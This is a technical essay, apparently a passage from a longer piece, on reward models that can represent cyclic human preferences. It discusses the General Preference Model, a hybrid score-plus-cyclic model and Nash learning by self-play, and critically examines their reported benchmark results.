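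The simulated response times depended on preference strength, which favours the method. With real answers, reading time would obscure that link. Agreement between annotators is also a proxy for preference strength, and by that measure the preference would be stronger in the misspelled egg example than in the dangerous dose example.

The strength of a preference also lets us infer other preferences, but the inferences are correct only if a score exists. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if someone strongly prefers X to Z but only weakly prefers X to Y, we can infer that she prefers Y to Z without asking. This fails for the rater who picked the improved egg answer A+ over A 95 percent of the time, and over the long, friendly answer D only 60 percent of the time. We would infer that she prefers D to A, but she picks A over D 55 percent of the time. The inference is wrong even though her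 preferences are transitive, because A+ and A are easy to compare and D is hard to compare with either.

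## Preference models that allow cycles

A reward model can't represent a cycle because it scores each answer separately with a single number. Models that take both answers as input together can represent cycles, and so can models that give each answer several numbers.

### Reading both answers together

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and two answers as a single text and directly outputs P(A,B), the probability that A is preferred to B. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. The first adds a layer to a language model to predict which answer won. The second, from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts a language model to act as an expert at rating summaries and reply with "1" or "2". Both compute the probability for each pair separately, so P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) can all be two thirds.

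Allowing cycles takes more computation. Scoring K answers takes K runs of a reward model, but comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2 runs of a pairwise model. For 500 answers, that is 124,750 runs instead of 500. A knockout tournament would need only 499, but its winner can depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A meets B first, A advances and loses to C, but if B meets C first, B advances and loses to A.

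A pairwise model's output also depends on the order of the answers, because a language model processes text from beginning to end. Shuffling the order during training reduces the effect, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric. Developers can remove the asymmetry by running each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds, but this doubles the computation.

### A direction for each answer

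Zhang and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, the General Preference Model. A language model reads each answer once, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector, which is a short list of numbers. With two numbers per answer, v(A) = (a₁, a₂) and v(B) = (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that A beats B are

$$s(A,B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1.$$

We can draw each vector as an arrow from a common centre. If all arrows have length 1, s(A,B) is the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. A therefore beats B whenever B's arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's.

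| Angles of A, B and C | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 30°, 60° | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| 0°, 90°, 180° | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 0°, 120°, 240° | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Arrows that are close together form a ranking, as in the first row. The second row has log-odds of 1, 1 and 0, which is the earlier example that no set of scores could fit. In the third row, the arrows are evenly spaced around the circle, 120 degrees apart, and form a cycle. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, and log-odds of 0.87 correspond to a probability of 70 percent.

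Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry. P(A,B) and P(B,A) therefore add to one, and an answer compared with itself wins half the time. The model thus enforces irreflexivity and asymmetry but does not require transitivity.

Arrows of length 1 can't produce a win rate above 73 percent, so the full model multiplies the log-odds by a factor computed from the prompt. A factor of 0.8 turns the 70 percent cycle into the earlier cycle with win rates of two thirds. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the log-odds by ten in their experiments, which would turn a 70 percent win rate into 99.98 percent.

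An ordinary reward model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r(A), 1). The formula then gives r(A) − r(B), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Vectors with more numbers allow more complicated patterns, because the model splits the numbers into pairs, applies the formula to each pair and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2n numbers can reproduce any log-odds among n answers. The models they trained used vectors of two to eight numbers. That is enough to represent any pattern among three answers if the lengths of the arrows can vary, but not every pattern among hundreds.

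### A score plus a cyclic part

The General Preference Model can't represent an answer D that beats every member of a cycle if it uses only two numbers per answer. D beats only answers whose arrows are less than half a turn ahead of its own, and answers whose arrows all lie within the same half turn form a ranking, so they can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that representing D and the cycle together takes at least four numbers per answer.

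The paper also claims that however many numbers each vector has, some cycle leaves no room for such a D. The proof doesn't establish this. It copies the same circular arrangement into every pair of numbers and shows that no vector for D then beats all the others. But with four or more numbers, the model could use two for the cycle and another two for D, as the paper does in its example with four. The proof therefore shows that a trained model may have learned vectors that leave no room for D, but not that better vectors don't exist.

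Their own model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds a score to the vectors:

$$s(A,B)=r(A)-r(B)+c(A,B)$$

where c(A,B) is the log-odds from a General Preference Model. Suppose A, B and C have equal scores and arrows 120 degrees apart, and D scores 2 points more. With arrows of length 1, c lies between −1 and 1, so D's log-odds against each of the others lie between 1 and 3, wherever its arrow points. D therefore wins between 73 and 95 percent of the time, and A, B and C still form their cycle.

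The formula resembles HodgeRank's split between score gaps and a cyclic remainder, but training doesn't guarantee the same separation. The second part is purely cyclic only if the arrows average to zero across answers. If they mostly point one way, some answers beat the average answer, and c contains a second score. Huang and colleagues found an average vector of (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model. Its length is about 0.53, on a scale where 0 means that the arrows cancel out and 1 means that they all point the same way. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may capture some of the ranking. Its size therefore doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

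### Training without a best answer

Without a score to raise, developers need another goal for training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* sets up a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and the model whose answer raters prefer wins. Write π(A) for the probability that the first model gives answer A, and π′(B) for the probability that the second gives B. The first model wins at the rate

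$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{A,B}\pi(A)\,\pi'(B)\,P(A,B),$$

where identical answers count as half a win. Training looks for the π with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

A solution always exists when there are finitely many answers. Because both models choose from the same answers, no other model beats the solution more than half the time. If both models play it, neither can gain by changing alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

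In the cycle with win rates of two thirds, a model that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. Suppose instead that a model gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rate is

- ½ + (c − b)/6 against a model that always gives A,
- ½ + (a − c)/6 against one that always gives B,
- ½ + (b − a)/6 against one that always gives C.

None of these can be below one half, so c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a. All three must then be equal, so the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

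Score-based training can leave a model far from this solution. Under equal sampling, this cycle produces equal scores, so a model that starts by giving A 80 percent of the time and the other two answers 10 percent each would stay there. A rival that always gives C would beat it 62 percent of the time.

The Nash solution also avoids two weaknesses of a pooled score. Adding an exact copy of C makes no important difference, because C and its copy share the third that C had before. And if one answer beats every other by majority, the solution is to give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution is a single answer only in this case. In their example with five raters, the pooled score put A first although most raters preferred C, whereas Nash learning would give C.

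When the majorities in a cycle differ, the solution may not favor the answer with the highest average win rate. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent and C beats A 60 percent. A has the highest average win rate, but the solution gives A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds. A model that often gave B would lose to one that gave A, because A beats B so clearly. The solution therefore gives B rarely, which makes C a safe choice, since only B beats it. A larger majority for A over B would increase C's share rather than A's.

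The solution can leave out a member of a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two thirds of the time. B also beats D, and C also beats A, by the same margin. The solution gives A, B and C each a third of the time and never gives D, which beats only A.

### Self-play in rounds

Nobody can list all the answers a language model might give, so developers approximate the solution by self-play, in which the model competes against its own answers. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), as Huang and colleagues describe it, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. If w_t(A) is answer A's average win rate against the model's answers in round t, the update is

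$$\pi_{t+1}(A)\propto\pi_t(A)\,e^{\eta\,w_t(A)}$$

where η sets the size of the step. Within a round, this is again training on one number per answer. Cycles can affect the result only because developers recalculate the number after the model has changed. Some other methods compare the model with a fixed opponent throughout, which amounts to using a single score for the whole of training.

In the cycle with win rates of two thirds, a model that mostly gives A will first learn to give more C, which beats A. It then shifts towards B, which beats C, and back towards A, which beats B. With a fixed step size, the probabilities don't settle at a third each unless they start there. The average of their logarithms is highest when all three are equal, and it falls in every round, so the model circles that solution and drifts away from it.

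The convergence proofs in Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues apply to the average of all versions of the model, rather than the last version. They assume smaller steps when there are more rounds, and the average's distance from the solution shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. To use that average, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each prompt. Both papers instead evaluate the individual versions from three rounds. Raheja and Pochhi mention a newer method, EGPO, whose last version converges.

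The solution also depends on what the models are trained to increase. Zhang and colleagues' own method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), uses average log-odds instead of the average win rate, which gives more weight to lopsided preferences. In the cycle with majorities of 90, 60 and 60 percent, this raises C's share from 67 to 73 percent. Win rates suit a developer who wants the model that is hardest to beat in single comparisons.

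### Whether raters want a random choice

A model may not please anyone very much even if no other model beats it more than half the time. The three raters who cared about accuracy, clarity and brevity would each get their favourite, second and last choices equally often if the model gave each answer a third of the time. If it always gave A, one rater would always get her favourite and another would always get her last choice. Mixing the answers is fairer over many prompts, but someone who asks only once gets a random answer.

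Liu and colleagues argue that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, and they see mixing answers as a way to preserve minority preferences. But Nash learning mixes answers because of cycles, and there can be a minority without a cycle. In the example with five raters, two rank C last, yet Nash learning always gives C. If 51 percent of raters prefer one of two answers, Nash learning never gives the answer that the other 49 percent prefer.

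Choosing between answers at random makes most sense when raters disagree about values and nobody can tell which user holds which view. If the model can find out that a user wants a short answer, it can please her every time by giving her one. If a cycle comes from mistakes about facts, as when a model judge gave contradictory verdicts on the population of Denver, choosing at random means the model will sometimes give a wrong answer.

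Raters compared only single answers, so their choices can't show whether they would accept a random mix of answers. The win-rate formula assumes that a model that picks among answers at random should be judged only by how often its answers win. It also counts every win equally, so win rates are no better than scores at distinguishing a dangerous dose from a spelling mistake.

### Cycles made by switching criteria

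These models succeed most clearly on cycles that researchers constructed. Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, in which an AI model had rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to the same prompt that could form a cycle if the criterion changed from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on a third criterion. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 entries each.

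The General Preference Model predicted 100 percent of the preferences in all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry reward models reached 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 percent. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to the best possible for a model that gives each answer a single score, since any ranking of a three-answer cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right. Zhang and colleagues compare these results with random guessing. They measured accuracy on the training dataset, though with different comparison pairs, so the test doesn't show whether the model would recognise cycles on new prompts.

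These datasets show that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, but they give no evidence that people produce them. No person compared the answers, and a judge who kept to one criterion would have ranked them without a cycle. An appendix gives two examples meant to show that cycles can arise even when the criterion stays the same. In one, about an arts centre in Mississippi, the paper suggests that some people would prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for discussing the right institution, and C to A for thoroughness. But the reasons still change from pair to pair, and the paper attributes the preferences to different people. The ratings it lists for the three answers add up to 14, 13 and 17, which would put C first with no cycle.

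Huang and colleagues built cycles in the same way and added a fourth answer that beat the other three, so three of the six pairs involved the dominant answer and three formed the cycle. Accuracy rose in two stages, from 50 to 75 percent and then towards 100. At 75 percent, a model had learned which answer was dominant but was still guessing about the cycle. The hybrid reached 75 percent sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per answer and ended with higher accuracy, even when the hybrid had only three.

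### Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks

On ordinary benchmarks, the advantage is much smaller. RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether it picks the best of four. The table gives average accuracy for the best vector size each paper reports. The 2025 rows are from Zhang and colleagues, and the 2026 rows are from Huang and colleagues, who retrained all the models.

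| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, 2025 | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, 2026 | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B, 2025 | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B, 2026 | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B, 2026 | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B, 2026 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

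The largest gain, 7.4 points for Gemma in 2025, shrank to 1.2 points in 2026, mostly because the retrained Bradley–Terry model did almost 5 points better. Choosing the best vector size after seeing the results also favours the newer models, because the Bradley–Terry model has only one size.

Even a reliable gain on these benchmarks would not be evidence of cycles, because the benchmarks fix in advance which answers are better, and a single score per answer could in principle get every item right. The gains must therefore come from how well the models learn, and cycles are only one of several possible explanations for that. The General Preference Model has more outputs than a reward model and a factor that depends on the prompt, and both might help it learn an ordinary ranking.

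Neither paper's ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time) distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues vary the number of outputs, the factor computed from the prompt and the rule that fixes the vectors' length. Huang and colleagues remove that factor, the length rule and a limit on the scores. A fairer comparison would give a reward model the same number of extra outputs and the same dependence on the prompt, but combine everything into one score per answer. If that model did as well as the hybrid, cycles would not explain the gain.

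The ablations also suggest that differences of about one point are hard to interpret. Removing the length rule from the larger hybrid based on Llama raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.7 to 71.3 percent, higher than every complete version of the model. The same change lowered the smaller hybrid's accuracy by 1 point. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's results on prompts with several correct answers, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 102 prompts. That would mean the hybrid got two more prompts right than the Bradley–Terry model with Gemma, and one more with Llama.

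### Win rates of trained language models

Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of preference model to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They then compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. The benchmark reports a plain win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. These were the results after three rounds, with "BT" for Bradley–Terry and "GPM" for the General Preference Model.

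| Preference model and method | Win rate, BT | Win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, BT | Length-controlled, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The General Preference Model always has the higher plain win rate, but across all three rounds it has the higher length-controlled rate in only 2 of 12 comparisons. Models trained with it wrote answers that were 17 to 65 percent longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors reward comprehensive answers, but the results fit the simpler explanation that the trained models benefited from the judge's preference for longer answers. When the researchers corrected for length during training, the length-controlled rates after one round were nearly equal, at 45.55 and 45.51 percent.

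The hybrid does better on this measure. The next table shows its results after three rounds of SPPO. GPT-4o mini judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Turbo judged Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The starting model scored 33.1 percent on AlpacaEval and 29.9 percent on Arena-Hard. All AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Preference model | AlpacaEval, Gemma 2B | AlpacaEval, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Gemma 2B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B |
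|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

Most of the hybrid's advantage comes with the small Gemma as the preference model. With Llama, the plain hybrid and the Bradley–Terry model score the same on AlpacaEval and less than a point apart on Arena-Hard.

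In the last row, Huang and colleagues changed the weights of the two parts from round to round, multiplying the score gap by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t in round t. In the first round, their preferred setting, λ = 1, doubles the score gap and removes the cyclic part. By the third round, the cyclic part has only 42 percent of its normal weight. The best results therefore came from training that relied mostly on the score.

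Another setting, λ = −2, makes the score's weight negative in all three rounds, so a higher score counts against an answer. The trained model still improved from 33.1 to 37.3 percent on AlpacaEval. This improvement would be hard to explain if the other part of the hybrid contained only cycles, because the model would then have no overall ranking to learn from it. The result fits the earlier finding that the arrows don't average to zero.

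All these win rates come from model judges. Huang and colleagues had one person judge 500 pairs of answers from AlpacaEval, and that person agreed with GPT-4o mini on 88 percent of them. That is high agreement, but one person's verdicts can't show whether GPT-4o mini reflects the preferences of a population whose members disagree.

The benchmarks also don't measure whether a trained model meets the goal of Nash learning, which is that no other model beats it. They compare each trained model with one fixed opponent, such as GPT-4 Turbo. If preferences are cyclic, a model can beat that opponent often and still lose to other models. A direct test would compare the trained models with one another and search for other models that beat them.

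### The case for keeping the score

A single score for each answer remains the standard. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the Bradley–Terry model underlies PPO and GRPO, which train on rewards, and DPO and SimPO, which train directly on comparisons. A single score takes less compute than pairwise models, but hardly less than the General Preference Model or the hybrid, which also process each answer only once.

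Scores are also simpler to use. The best of 500 answers is the one with the highest score, and adding or removing answers doesn't change the scores of the others. With vectors, developers need a further rule, such as choosing the answer with the highest average log-odds against the rest. That average depends on which other answers the language model wrote. If it wrote many near-copies of C, the averages of answers that beat C would rise.

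The strongest reason to keep the score is that it filters out noise. In an earlier example, an orderly rater produced cycles 22 percent of the time. A model that can represent cycles may learn these accidental cycles as preferences, whereas a score averages over them.

To estimate how much this averaging helps, suppose raters compare every pair among ten nearly equal answers n times. Estimating a pair's log-odds from that pair alone gives a variance of about 4/n. The gap between the fitted scores of A and B also uses all the indirect comparisons, such as A with C and C with B, so its variance is only a fifth as large. But the scores leave out the cyclic part. With 20 comparisons per pair, they still predict preferences better on average than the separate estimates unless the cyclic part is typically larger than 0.4 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 60 to 40. With 5 comparisons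 per pair, the threshold is 0.8.

A hybrid could in principle get the benefits of both if developers penalised the cyclic part to keep it near zero unless the comparisons supported it. But most prompts in training data have only two answers. For those prompts, a score gap of 1 and a cyclic part of 1 predict the same verdict, so the comparisons can't support one over the other.
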